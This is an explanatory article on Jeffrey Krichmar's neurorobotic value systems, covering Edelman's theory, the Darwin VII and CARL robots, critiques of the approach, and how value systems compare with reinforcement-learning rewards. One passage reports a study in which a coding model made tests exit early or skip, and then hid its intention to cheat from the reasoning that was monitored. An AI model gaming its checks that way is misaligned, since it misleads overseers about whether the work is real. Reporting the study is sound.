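# Jeffrey Krichmar on value systems as the basis for robot motivation and goals

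## Edelman's theory and Krichmar's claim that robots need innate values

Jeffrey Krichmar is a professor of cognitive sciences and computer science at the University of California, Irvine. He builds neurorobots, robots whose controllers imitate some aspect of a nervous system, to test theories of the brain and look for ways to make machines more capable. He has argued since at least 2007 that such a robot needs a value system, a part of its simulated nervous system that signals when an event matters and so changes what the robot learns and does. He took the idea from Gerald Edelman, the biologist who directed the institute where Krichmar worked before moving to Irvine in 2008.

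Krichmar's fullest recent statement of the claim is in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (Krichmar and Hwu, May 2022), which recommends that a robot start out with "a basic assumption of what is good and bad" for its health and well-being. The designer supplies this assumption, much as evolution does for an animal. When something good or bad happens, the value system registers the event and triggers a reflex, such as approach or withdrawal. The robot then learns which stimuli came before the event and uses them to get more good outcomes and fewer bad ones.

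Something similar happens when a toddler eats biscuits. The child innately likes the taste of sugar and swallows by reflex. If the biscuits always come in a striped packet, the stripes soon excite the child too, even though the child didn't inherit a liking for stripes and the parents didn't teach one.

Neurons are cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. The strength of a connection is how much activity in one neuron affects the next, and much of learning consists of changes in these strengths. Neuromodulators are brain chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that broadly affect neural activity and how readily connections change. Krichmar regards them as the brain's value systems, in which dopamine signals reward and serotonin is involved in avoiding harm. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a numerical reward for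 its actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time.

### Selection among neuronal groups

Edelman, who died in 2014 aged 84, worked in immunology before he turned to the brain. Seth (2014), a former colleague, notes in the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist* that Edelman was a Nobel laureate at 43. He won the prize for working out the structure of antibodies. The immune system produces an enormous variety of antibodies before it meets a new invader, and the cells whose antibodies happen to fit the invader then multiply. Edelman thought that the brain also works by selecting from existing variety. He proposed the theory of neuronal group selection in 1978 and later called it Neural Darwinism.

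In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) explains that two observations prompted his theory. The first is that individual brains differ in their fine wiring far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine, yet animals of the same species all come to behave in ways typical of that species. The second is that a newborn animal does not find the world already divided into objects and events. Krichmar recalls in *Neurorobotics* (2018) that "The world is an unlabeled place" was a saying at Edelman's institute. Edelman concluded that the brain cannot be a computer that applies fixed instructions to well-defined input.

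In Edelman's account, selection begins before birth. Genes influence but do not fully determine how cells divide, migrate, connect and die, so each brain region develops many varied neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of tightly connected neurons. As the animal behaves, experience strengthens some connections and weakens others, so groups whose responses served it well respond more readily the next time. Edelman explicitly distinguishes this from natural selection in evolution, because the favored connections are strengthened in place and nothing reproduces.

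In Edelman's theory, the brain's many separate maps stay coordinated through reentry, a constant two-way exchange of signals between groups in different maps. In the toddler, some groups respond to the sight of the stripes and others to the crackle of the packet. Reentry strengthens the links between these groups until the child perceives the stripes and the crackle as belonging to one object.

A rule that only strengthens connections between neurons that fire together can't favor useful movements over useless ones. A toddler who flails at the packet will sometimes knock it to the floor and sometimes bring it to the mouth. Activity was equally well correlated within the set of neuronal groups that produced each movement, so the rule would strengthen both. Evolution selects through death and reproduction, but a brain needs something inside it that marks certain outcomes as better.

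Edelman proposes that evolution has given animals circuits that respond to outcomes of adaptive worth, and he calls what these circuits embody "values". One of his examples is "seeing is better than not seeing". In a simulated nervous system, this value becomes a rule that strengthens whichever connections were active just before the center of the retina received strong stimulation. The rule contains no instructions for moving an eye, and no outside observer measures the error. Edelman and his colleagues tested rules of this kind in Darwin III, a simulated creature with one eye and a jointed arm, which learned to track objects and reach for them. When they removed the value networks, its behavior no longer converged.

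Edelman reports that result as expected, and it was, since his group had built Darwin III with value as its only source of direction. The experiment confirms that selection of this kind needs a criterion. It doesn't show whether a robot that learns in another way, such as by copying a human demonstrator, needs one too. Edelman also says that the values in any one of his automata are arbitrary. Natural selection has tested an animal's values over many generations, but a robot's designer has to choose its values with little guidance from the theory.

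Critics have also objected to the word "selection" itself. Francis Crick published a critique in 1989 titled "Neural Edelmanism", and Edelman replied that such critics had misunderstood what selection is. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, a 2008 paper, uses a stricter definition, under which a unit of selection must replicate and pass on its variations. It classes the models from Edelman's group as hill-climbing, a search that tries variations and keeps the ones that do better. This classification weakens the biological analogy considerably, but the argument for value does not depend on that analogy. Hill-climbing also needs a measure of which variations do better, and value provides it in Edelman's models. The drawback for Edelman is that his theory then looks less like a rival to computational accounts of learning and more like a related theory.

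### Innate value, acquired value and goals

The toddler's response to sugar is an innate value. It is present before learning and concerns only a taste, not biscuits, packets or shelves. The liking for stripes is an acquired value, which the child has only because stripes have regularly come before sugar. If the parents filled the striped packet with plain crackers for a month, the excitement at the stripes would fade, but the response to sugar would stay the same.

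A goal involves more than either. Suppose the child sees the packet on a high shelf and drags a chair over to reach it. The child does not have the packet yet, and chooses actions because they lead to having it. The chair is useful for this even though it is not sweet and has never predicted anything sweet. Value can also be present without a goal. A child strapped into a high chair, unable to reach the shelf, may still be delighted by the sight of the stripes.

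In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi, Edelman and colleagues (1994) modeled how a neutral cue comes to have value. Their simulated nervous system started with only innate value. It learned to turn its eye so that a visual stimulus fell on the center of its gaze, because a value signal adjusted the connections involved in that movement. They then made the connections leading into the value system modifiable as well. This allowed a stimulus that had reliably preceded an innately valuable event to activate the value system by itself, and learning improved.

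The group then studied second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains value from another cue whose own value was learned. For the toddler, this might be the squeak of the cupboard door before the striped packet appears. The model learned to tell sounds apart in this way without any direct positive reinforcement, even when the researchers added slight negative reinforcement. These were very simple simulated tasks, but the result with negative reinforcement suggests that acquired value can outweigh a mild innate penalty, so what such a system comes to favor may drift somewhat from what its designer built in.

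The model shows how a chain of cues can lead back to something innately good, which is useful for learning sequences of behavior. But a creature could follow such a chain one cue at a time without representing where it ends, so the model does not explain goals like the toddler's. Krichmar and Hwu make this distinction a little less clear when they write that a robot will try to maximize the good value it acquires, since trying to maximize something sounds like having a goal. In 2018, Krichmar listed value systems and prediction separately when he added them to the computer scientist Jeff Hawkins's list of features that intelligent systems need (rapid lifelong learning, sparse representations and a body). If prediction is a separate requirement, value alone is not enough for the toddler to reach the chair.

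### From Edelman's institute to Irvine

The 1994 model came out of The Neurosciences Institute, then in New York, which Edelman directed. Karl Friston had come there from London, trained in mathematics and physics. Friston (2012), in *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, a memoir whose anecdotes he warns may not all be true, describes telling a group meeting that value learning had formal links to dynamic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best sequence of decisions. Edelman, who called such formalism "mathematosis", sent him to the library for six months to read the great biologists. The paper that followed had all its mathematics in an appendix. The episode helps explain why work on value systems developed in the language of biology, although reinforcement learning researchers were using equations to study closely related problems.

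Krichmar joined the institute as a result of its move to La Jolla, California. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had worked on real-time software in industry when, in late 1998, he saw an advertisement for a postdoctoral position there. His contact was Olaf Sporns, one of Friston's co-authors on the 1994 paper. The institute was already building brain-based devices, Edelman's name for physical robots controlled by a simulated nervous system, and one of them could learn to predict the value of objects. Looking back in 2018, Krichmar singled out value as the part of Edelman's theory that mattered for robots, because it ties signals from the environment to the neuronal groups whose selection helps an animal survive.

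By 2007 he and Edelman had turned the institute's practice into a set of rules. Krichmar and Edelman (2008), in *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices*, first presented the year before, give six. An intelligent machine should have:

- a simulated brain with detailed anatomy and dynamics;
- the ability to sort unlabeled signals into categories without instruction;
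- a physical body;
- a task that a minimal set of innate behaviors or reflexes constrains at the outset;
- value systems, which adapt its behavior when an important event occurs;
- a design that allows comparison with data from animals.

Reflexes and value systems are separate here. In the toddler, swallowing is a reflex, while value makes the child more likely to reach for the packet next time. In the 2022 version, however, the innate value system both registers the event and triggers the reflex.

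Value systems were also part of Edelman's plan for a conscious machine. In 2006, probably in the spring, Krichmar told his colleagues about a conference in Bristol that had included sessions on machine consciousness. Edelman, who until then had not wanted to attempt a conscious machine, announced that it was time to build one and listed ten steps toward it without notes. Krichmar (2021) published the list in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, working from a page of his lab notebook and warning that his memory might be faulty. Value systems are third, after a reentrant architecture and a model of the thalamus and cortex. Edelman remarked that value could signal hunger and fear as well as reward. The later steps are a body, motor control, generalization in learning and memory, communication, thought and language, and finally "kindergarten", a course of teaching for the machine.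 Krichmar considers each step a career in itself, and says he chose the third as his focus when he moved to Irvine in 2008. He also wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet dealt adequately with any of the ten.

Krichmar's wording has changed over the years in ways that affect how much he is claiming. The 2008 principles refer to important events. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, say that value systems signal the salience of cues and are also a basic assumption about what is good and bad for an agent. The 2018 article returns to salience, and the 2021 one uses "salience or value". The 2022 paper ties good and bad to the robot's health and well-being, but acknowledges that existing value systems have no real connection to the robot's body.

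Salience is different from goodness. A saucepan lid crashing to the kitchen floor is salient to the toddler but may be neither good nor bad. A signal that something important has happened can make a learner pay attention and change, but it doesn't set the direction of that change, which Edelman's theory needed value to do. Krichmar and Röhrbein widen the term further by including curiosity, novelty and uncertainty among the things that can carry a value signal. Robots may well benefit from all of these, but widening the term makes the claim that a robot must have a value system less informative, because almost any signal that regulates learning would then qualify. The claim is most specific in its 2022 form, which holds that some things are good or bad for a particular robot from the start.

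Krichmar argues partly from example that robots need what animals have. In 2018 he wrote that biological intelligence is "an existence proof and currently our only working model", though he acknowledged that colleagues dispute whether machines have to follow it. An existence proof doesn't rule out other ways to achieve intelligence, and machines with little resemblance to a brain can do far more now than they could in 2018. His case is stronger for the robots he has in mind, which have to learn for themselves, over a lifetime, in surroundings that nobody has labeled for them.

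Value systems have been less prominent in Krichmar's recent work. His *Curriculum Vitae*, in a copy from June 2026, lists eleven journal and conference papers dated 2024 or 2025. Going by their titles, five concern navigation, two memory, and one neuromorphic computing (hardware and software modeled on neurons). The other three cover a cuttlefish-like robot, learning in predictive networks, and a measure of integrated information in simple evolved vehicles. None of the eleven titles mentions value, reward or neuromodulation. The most recent paper whose title does is a 2022 conference paper on neuromodulation in reinforcement learning, from the same year as his statement with Hwu.

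## How an innate value signal shapes what a robot learns

Darwin VII, a wheeled robot that Krichmar and Edelman described in 2002, learned to pick up metal blocks with stripes and to back away from blocks with blobs. It is a good example of a value system at work because its learning depended on a single innate sense, which its builders called taste.

Darwin VII came late in a series of similar robots. Darwin V was the value-predicting robot Krichmar found on his first visit to the institute. By 2000 the group had reached Darwin VI, whose simulated nervous system controlled a mobile platform called NOMAD (neurally organized mobile adaptive device). Krichmar told Bioprocess Online (2000) that Darwin VI began with "a preference for light and a specific taste" and had to learn everything else from experience. Darwin VII started with much the same equipment.

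### From taste to sight

*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) briefly describes the robot Darwin VII, and its supplement gives the details. The robot moved around a black enclosure scattered with 6-centimeter metal cubes, each with white stripes or white blobs on top. The sides of each cube conducted electricity either strongly or weakly, and contacts in the robot's gripper measured the conductivity. The builders arbitrarily defined strong conduction as a good taste and weak conduction as a bad one, and they gave the striped cubes the good taste.

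In an early encounter with a striped block, the robot rolls forward until its camera picks up something bright against the dark floor, and fixed connections steer it toward the object. As it gets closer, units in an early visual area respond to the short lines on the block. They excite a pattern of activity in a higher visual area, which is modeled on the part of the brain that responds to different kinds of object. This pattern does not yet influence the motor areas enough to make the robot act. The block slides into the gripper, the gripper closes, and the contacts measure the block's conductivity.

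The block conducts electricity well, so the units for good taste become active. Fixed connections carry their activity to the motor area for approach, which triggers an innate reflex, and to the value area. The value area then sends a diffuse signal to the auditory, visual and motor areas. While that signal lasts, connections between active units change more than usual. The stripes are still in view, so the connections from the visual pattern to the motor area for approach and to the value area grow stronger.

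After about ten encounters with a mix of blocks, the stripes alone excite the approach area enough to trigger the response. Edelman shows that the trained robot's approach units are active before the gripper touches the block. The stripes now also activate the value area, so they have acquired value, much like the toddler's striped packet.

A blob-patterned block conducts weakly, which activates the units for bad taste. These units excite both the value area and a separate motor area for avoidance, and the robot learns to back away from blobs on sight.

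### The learning rule

The simulation updated every connection in cycles of about 200 milliseconds. For a connection from unit j to unit i that depends on value, the rule for Darwin VII, in the form that Edelman gave in 2007, is:

Δcᵢⱼ(t + 1) = V(t) × [η × sᵢ(t) × BCM(sᵢ) − ε × (cᵢⱼ(t) − cᵢⱼ(0))]

- cᵢⱼ(t) is the strength of the connection at cycle t, and cᵢⱼ(0) is its strength at the start.
- Δcᵢⱼ(t + 1) is the change in that strength at the next cycle.
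- V(t) is value.
- η (eta) is the learning rate, a fixed number that sets how large each change is.
- sᵢ(t) is the activity of the receiving unit, from 0 (silent) to 1 (maximal).
- BCM(sᵢ) is a function named after the neuroscientists Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro. It is negative when the receiving unit is only weakly active and positive when its activity passes a threshold, and the threshold moves up or down with the unit's activity.
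- ε (epsilon) sets how fast a connection drifts back toward its starting strength if nothing keeps strengthening it.

The printed formula omits sⱼ(t), the activity of the sending unit, although the accompanying text says that the change also depends on it. The rule for connections that do not depend on value includes this term. The omission is probably a mistake, since without sⱼ every connection into an active motor unit would strengthen, including those from visual units that had not responded to the block.

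The value signal, V, depends on the average activity of the value area over nine cycles, or a little under two seconds. The first and last cycles have little weight and the fifth and sixth have full weight, so the signal builds up and peaks about a second after the taste.

A simplified version of the rule makes the effect of value easier to see: change = learning rate × input activity × output activity × value. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1, that a unit responding to stripes has an activity of 0.8, and that a unit for approach has an activity of 0.5. The connection between them starts at 0.20. Each encounter then changes it by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × value, which is 0.04 × value. If the activities stay the same each time, five encounters give these results:

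| Value | Change per encounter | Strength after five encounters | Push toward approach from sight alone (0.8 × strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.04 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| −1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Darwin VII, a response required the activity of one motor area to exceed that of the other by 0.3. If the same threshold applies here and the avoidance area is inactive, five encounters with positive value are just enough for the stripes alone to trigger approach. If the value is zero, the robot's response to striped blocks would not change however many it met, and if the value is negative, the stripes lose what little influence they had.

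The multiplication also explains how one diffuse signal can produce specific learning. The value signal also reaches the connections from blob units to the approach area, but blob units are inactive while the robot looks at stripes. Their input activity is 0, so those connections don't change.

In 2010 Krichmar wrote that in value systems generally, positive value makes a behavior more likely in similar situations and negative value makes it less likely, as the table shows. In Darwin VII, however, V was never zero or negative, because its formula starts from 1 and only adds to it. A bad taste therefore raised V just as a good one did. The robot learned to avoid blobs because a bad taste also excited the avoidance area at the same moment, so the connection from blobs to avoidance was the one that grew stronger.

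Darwin VII's reflexes, then, distinguished good from bad. The value signal marked an event as worth learning from, which fits the description in Edelman's supplement of a signal for "salient sensory events". Krichmar later defined a value system as a basic assumption about what is good and bad for the robot, a definition that fits Darwin VII only if the reflexes count as part of the value system. Because V never dropped below 1, connections must also have kept changing at a basic rate when the robot had tasted nothing, so value sped up learning that was already under way.

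### What the robots learned

Darwin VII's simulated nervous system had 19,556 units and about 450,000 connections. Each unit represented the average activity of about 100 real neurons. The system was too large for the robot to carry, so it ran on a cluster of up to 12 desktop-class computers that exchanged signals with the robot by radio.

Edelman reports results for seven "subjects", which shared the same physical robot and overall anatomy but started with different random connections and had different histories in the enclosure. Training consisted of ten encounters with good-tasting blocks and ten with bad-tasting ones. At first the subjects picked up both kinds equally often, and only taste triggered a response. After training, more than 90% of their responses were correct, and sight alone could trigger them. The group also studied reversal learning by swapping the tastes of the two patterns,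 but Edelman gives no figures for it.

Twenty encounters is not many, but the task was fairly easy. The designers had given the early visual area separate detectors for blobs, horizontal lines and vertical lines, so part of the sorting was built in. Edelman's account also doesn't mention a run with the value area disconnected. The 90% figure shows that a robot with this design can learn the task, but not how much of the learning was due to value.

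In *Machine Psychology*, an abstract for a talk in Lisbon, Krichmar (2002) adds that the subjects came to respond similarly to the blocks, though their connections changed in highly individual ways. Edelman's theory predicts this because selection can produce the same behavior through different circuits. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because many other kinds of neural network also end up with different connections when they start from different random ones.

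In Darwin V, which had learned the same distinction between stripes and blobs, researchers disabled acquired value, the part of the value system that lets sights come to trigger it. *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* reports that value then failed to transfer to stimuli that came before an innately important event, and that learned aversions quickly faded. The aversions probably faded because a robot that backs away from blobs no longer tastes them, so the innate signal can't reinforce the aversion. With acquired value, the sight of the blobs produces its own value signal, which maintains the aversion.

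Darwin VII's designers built in rolling forward, backing away from walls, steering toward bright objects, and gripping. They also supplied the two tastes and the reflexes they trigger, the visual detectors, and the learning rule. The robot learned which appearance went with which taste. It could also learn which tone went with which taste, because the striped blocks gave off a higher tone than the others when the robot came near. Its design assigned no value to stripes, and the experimenters could have given the good taste to the blocks with blobs instead.

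### CARL and its colored floor

At Irvine, Krichmar later worked with a robot called CARL, also the acronym of his Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory. The robot had cameras, microphones, feelers and a simulated brain with more than 50,000 neurons and nearly two million connections (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2008). Software could trigger a reward signal when the robot saw one color, such as green, and it received a simulated shock when it saw another, such as red.

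The setting came partly from research on rats. New University's *CARL and the Brain* (2009) describes a floor of 25 tiles that lit up in red, green, blue and magenta. Krichmar and his colleague Brian Cox used behavioral data from Douglas Nitz's group at the University of California, San Diego, which measured how directly a rat turned its nose toward the light most likely to come on. Krichmar wanted to have CARL do what the rats did and then examine the robot's entire simulated brain, which nobody can do with a rat.

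Cox and Krichmar (2009), in *Neuromodulation as a robot controller*, give value a broader role than it had in Darwin VII. In their account, signals from neuromodulators make an animal focus on the right object, ignore distractions and respond quickly. Value therefore affects what the robot attends to as well as what it learns. A robot that works this way should pay more attention to both green and red than to a color that has never brought reward or shock, even though it should approach green and withdraw from red.

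The colors, like Darwin VII's stripes and blobs, had no innate value. They gained value for CARL only when the experimenters paired them with reward or shock. Darwin VII measured a physical property of each block with its gripper, whereas software generated CARL's reward and shock cues. The university's article describes the reward as a sense of happiness and puts "feel" in quotation marks, but the signal's effect on learning doesn't depend on the robot feeling anything.

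### The objection from Sussex

Marieke Rohde and Ezequiel Di Paolo share Krichmar's interest in bodies and environments but think a value system is the wrong thing to build. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation* (University of Sussex research report CSRP 584), they object to designs that put judgment in one part of the nervous system and behavior in another. In such a design, they argue, the parts that produce behavior have no access to value and must "blindly obey" the part that does. The value system applies preset criteria to preselected signals, so it is as rigid as the older, rule-based AI that these researchers reject and can deal only with situations its designer foresaw.

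They directly criticize Edelman, his colleagues Olaf Sporns and Paul Verschure, and a textbook by the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier. They do not discuss Krichmar, but their criticism is also relevant to him because his wording about a basic assumption of what is good and bad comes from Pfeifer. In lecture slides from the *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)*, Krichmar (2015) credits the wording to a later book by Pfeifer and Bongard.

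Rohde and Di Paolo supported their argument with a simulation of a round, two-wheeled agent. It had a light sensor on each side that registered only whether a light was in range. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and mutates the best members of a population, produced agents that drove toward lights and gave out a signal indicating how close they were. The signal had no effect on what the agents did.

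In the agent they analyze, the signal was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected the light, about 0.5 when both did, and about 0 otherwise. This amounts to "seeing on the left eye is good", a seemingly absurd standard of success that worked because of how this particular agent drove. The agent turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached it from one side, and then circled it counterclockwise, which kept the light on its left.

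Rohde and Di Paolo then kept the value network fixed and evolved only the three connections from sensors to motors, selecting for changes that raised the value signal. The agent quickly got worse at seeking light, and after 50 generations it was avoiding lights. The signal still rewarded light on the left, but once the agent moved differently, light on the left no longer meant that it was reaching its target. Rohde and Di Paolo call this "semantic drift". They conclude that a value signal that depends on behavior can't guide changes to that behavior, while one that is separate from behavior must have its meaning fixed in advance.

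The researchers partly acknowledge the experiment's limits. It used evolution in place of learning during a lifetime, and the task did not require any such learning. They also grant that designers of robot experiments can control conditions tightly enough to keep a signal's meaning fixed.

Darwin VII's taste signal came from the conductivity of the block in its gripper, and the robot could not make a blob-patterned block conduct better by driving differently. Its innate value was therefore not subject to the drift in the simulation, where the Sussex agent had to infer its success from its own habits of movement.

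These value systems were also less fixed than the objection implies. In both Darwin V and Darwin VII, experience changed the connections from vision to value, so more things could activate the value system. But this flexibility brings back some of the trouble, because a learned value can outlast the conditions that produced it. If the experimenters let a Darwin VII learn to avoid blobs and then gave the blobs the good taste, the robot would back away from nearly all of them and taste one only by mistake. Its avoidance would keep it from discovering the change, while each sight of a blob could activate the value area and help preserve the aversion. A child who avoids a hot stove benefits from the same effect, but the child also has other ways to learn that the stove is now cold.

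The criticism that the robot obeys its value signal blindly is more convincing. If the striped blocks rusted and stopped conducting well, Darwin VII would start to learn that stripes were bad, and no other part of its nervous system could treat the taste as a faulty reading. A robot with several senses of good and bad might do better, since one could offset another, but the designer would still have to choose each of them.

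Rohde and Di Paolo's remaining objection is that a fixed value system makes new values impossible. Acquired value only partly answers this. Darwin VII could come to value stripes, a high-pitched tone, or in principle anything else its sensors could detect that reliably came before a good taste. But it valued these things only as signs of a good taste, and it could not come to value something that had never been connected with taste.

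## How value systems differ from reward functions in machine learning

Darwin VII's taste signal looks a lot like the reward in reinforcement learning, because the designer chose it in advance and it changed what the robot learned to do. Krichmar's later robots are less like reinforcement-learning agents, because they have several value signals that affect attention and behavior directly, sometimes without any learning. Krichmar and Röhrbein don't consider how to design a reward function, and neither do Krichmar and Hwu in their discussion of value systems, so the contrast here is inferred from Krichmar's robots and his remarks about value.

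### How a reward function trains an agent

Krichmar's group has used reward functions too. In *Neuromodulated Patience for Robot and Self-Driving Vehicle Navigation*, Xing, Zou and Krichmar (2019) trained a six-wheeled robot to follow the sidewalks of a hilly campus park. One neural network picked out the road in photos from a smartphone on the robot, and a second chose how sharply to steer. The robot received a reward for staying on the road and a penalty for leaving it. After roughly 500 training trials it could follow the road, though nobody had specified how to take any particular bend.

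A reward often comes many steps after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, deals with this delay by having the agent forecast its future reward and correct each forecast in light of the next one. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- δ (delta) is the error, or how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent forecast.
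- r is the reward the agent has just received.
- s is the situation the agent was in, and s′ is the one it is in now.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's forecasts of the total reward still to come from each situation.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the learning rule for Darwin VII, V was the strength of a value signal at one moment. Here it is a forecast.

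Suppose a robot much like Darwin VII learned by this method. It sees a striped block and forecasts a reward of 2. It then grips the block and forecasts 5, but it has not tasted anything yet, so the reward so far is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. If the learning rate is 0.1, the forecast for seeing stripes rises by a tenth of the error, from 2 to 2.25. If a good taste then brings a reward of 10 and the encounter ends, the error is 10 − 5 = 5, and the forecast for gripping rises too. If the robot tastes nothing, the error is −5 and that forecast falls. After many good-tasting blocks, the forecasts settle at 10 for gripping and 9 for seeing stripes, and the errors disappear. The stripes have acquired value, as they did for Darwin VII, which learned by a different rule.

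Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI traces the method to experiments on conditioning in animals, and neuroscientists later used it to interpret the activity of dopamine neurons. These neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and fall silent when it is worse, much as δ rises and falls. Some researchers have questioned this account in recent years, but Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports new evidence for it. At least one of Krichmar's value systems therefore has a close counterpart in machine learning.

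### When the score and the intention come apart

Reward engineering means designing a reward function so that the agent trained on it behaves as intended. This is difficult because the agent learns whatever behavior raises its score, and the score covers only what the designer thought to measure.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI described training a language model to write code by rewarding it when the code passed automated tests. The model learned to exploit a flaw that let its program exit before all the tests had run, and it also learned to make the testing software skip tests. Both tricks earned the reward without working code. When the researchers penalized written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

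The sidewalk robot's reward had similar gaps, although they caused no reported trouble. It depended on what a neural network classified as road, so the robot would still have earned the reward on a dirt patch if the network had misclassified the dirt as road. The reward also did not depend on whether the robot was making progress toward its destinations, which came from a list supplied by separate software.

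### Several kinds of value

Krichmar's early work at Irvine used one signal for good and one for bad. In a Conduct Science interview from about 2018, *Under the Microscope with Dr. Jeffrey Krichmar*, he calls the robot CARL's signals "pretty much" binary and says his group has since moved on to several signals that interact.

The signals in a value system differ mainly in what triggers them. Dopamine signals reward and serotonin signals harm, though Krichmar and Hwu also link serotonin to how impulsively an animal acts. Noradrenaline signals that something unexpected has happened. Acetylcholine increases attention to important features and reduces it to distractions. All four systems respond strongly to novelty, and each can affect the others.

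His group tested the two attention-related chemicals on a Toyota service robot that had to guess what a person wanted. The person's goal was to eat, read, work on a computer or say hello, and it changed from time to time without warning. Simulated acetylcholine tracked how uncertain the robot should be about which goal applied, and directed its attention to matching objects, such as an apple if the goal was to eat. When the goal changed, a burst of simulated noradrenaline made the robot drop its earlier guess and shift its attention. Both signals regulated how much the robot relied on what it already believed, and neither represented anything good or bad.

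The sidewalk study used serotonin to model patience. The robot had to visit a series of points in order, and the serotonin setting determined how long it searched for one before skipping ahead. Xing and colleagues ran six trials at each setting in a flat park. With low serotonin the robot skipped nine points, after an average search of 68 seconds, and with high serotonin it skipped two, after 97 seconds. In the hilly park, where poor GPS reception made some points hard to find, the robot skipped points in all four trials even with high serotonin. It reached every point in a fifth trial that added the road-following network, but a single trial is weak evidence.

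This robot combined a reward function with a value system. It learned to steer from the reward, while the serotonin setting changed how long it persisted without training it. The experimenters fixed the setting themselves, but suggest that a learning algorithm should ideally adjust it.

### The open-field robot

Krichmar's most detailed example of value changing behavior without reward learning is a small robot that avoided bright light. *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling* (Krichmar, 2013) describes the experiment, which is based on the open-field test, in which researchers put a rodent in an unfamiliar enclosure. The animal usually stays near its nest or the walls at first and ventures into the middle later. Researchers measure its anxiety by how long it spends in the middle.

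The robot was an iRobot Create, a wheeled base related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with a laser range finder and a small laptop. Its docking station served as the nest. The robot had four ready-made behaviors, two that Krichmar called anxious (following the wall and looking for the dock) and two he called curious (heading into open space and approaching an object).

Three events could change the robot's behavior. Detecting an object excited the dopamine neuron, because Krichmar treated objects as potentially rewarding. Bright light excited the serotonin neuron, because rodents prefer the dark. A bump excited both neurons. Dopamine activity favored curious behaviors, while serotonin activity favored anxious ones and suppressed dopamine. Once a behavior began, simulated areas of the frontal cortex damped the neuromodulator that had triggered it. A filter based on acetylcholine and noradrenaline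 let through rare events but soon blocked repeated ones, such as constant bumping.

Each neuromodulator acted in two ways. Phasic activity was a short burst in response to an event and could trigger a new behavior immediately. Tonic activity was a background level that rose after an event and then slowly returned to normal, making one kind of behavior more likely for a while. Serotonin's tonic level started at twice dopamine's, so the robot tended to be cautious at first.

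Each trial lasted four minutes in the dark, except for ten seconds of light about halfway through. Krichmar ran five trials at each setting. With balanced settings, the light caused a burst of serotonin and a longer rise in its tonic level, and the robot went to the walls and the dock. It stayed near them for the first 50 seconds after the flash in all five trials. By 100 seconds after the flash, it was spending more than half its time crossing the middle or investigating the object there. In the trial Krichmar describes in most detail, tonic serotonin had fallen by then, and two object detections in quick succession raised dopamine enough to start the robot exploring.

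Krichmar then changed how long each chemical's tonic level stayed raised. With longer-lasting serotonin, the robot reacted to the light and remained anxious until the end of the trial. With very short-lived serotonin, it still reacted but soon went back to exploring. Longer-lasting dopamine made it more curious and more willing to enter the middle during or just after the flash, though it still reacted to the light. Very short-lived dopamine made it more withdrawn.

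Raising serotonin had a larger effect than raising dopamine, probably because serotonin suppressed dopamine in the model but dopamine did not directly suppress serotonin. It is less certain that the anxiety was permanent. If no new event raises tonic serotonin, Krichmar's equation removes half of any excess in about 34 seconds in the balanced setting and about 104 seconds in the high setting. The trial ended less than two minutes after the lights went off, so a longer trial might have shown the robot recovering.

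The experiment shows that two opposing signals with slowly changing levels are enough to produce a sensible sequence of caution and exploration, but not that they are necessary. Krichmar chose the time constants to suit a four-minute session, and he did not compare the robot with a simpler one, such as one programmed to go to the wall for a minute after any bright light. The match with animals is also only qualitative. In one study he cites, lowering serotonin made rats more anxious in the open field, whereas it made his robot bolder. He suggests that the treatment may have lowered the rats' serotonin too little to have the same effect.

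A reward function changes an agent by training it, and researchers can usually switch it off afterward without changing what the agent does. In the open-field robot, by contrast, the value system influenced behavior the whole time. The model's serotonin level temporarily altered how the robot responded to the next event. The model could not learn to associate a cue with a good or bad outcome, and only the connections in its attention filter changed.

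### Whether one number is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have good replies to this contrast, and Krichmar accepts some. He and Röhrbein note that researchers have often formalized value as reinforcement learning. Their examples include robots that learned to walk and to balance a pole.

One reply is that a designer can combine several drives into a single reward. A robot might gain 1 point for inspecting an object and lose 3 for each second in bright light. If it can remember recent events, it could learn to hide after a flash and come out later, as long as hiding earns more points overall. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, surveys value systems in these terms, treating motivation as a function that assigns a number to every possible situation, which the robot tries to increase. Other researchers calculate the reward from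 the state of the agent's body.

Reinforcement learning also has versions of curiosity. An agent can receive an intrinsic reward for novelty, for surprise or for getting better at something. Krichmar and Hwu count intrinsic motivation as a value system, and they cite an experiment in which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues set up a playground for a Sony robot dog that was motivated to explore and learn. The dog began with easy situations, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. *Modeling uncertainty-seeking behavior mediated by cholinergic influence on dopamine* (Belkaid and Krichmar, 2020) describes a similar idea in a model of the brain, where acetylcholine acts on dopamine neurons to give uncertain options a bonus, which makes the model more likely to choose them. A programmer could add the same bonus to an ordinary learning algorithm with one line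 of code.

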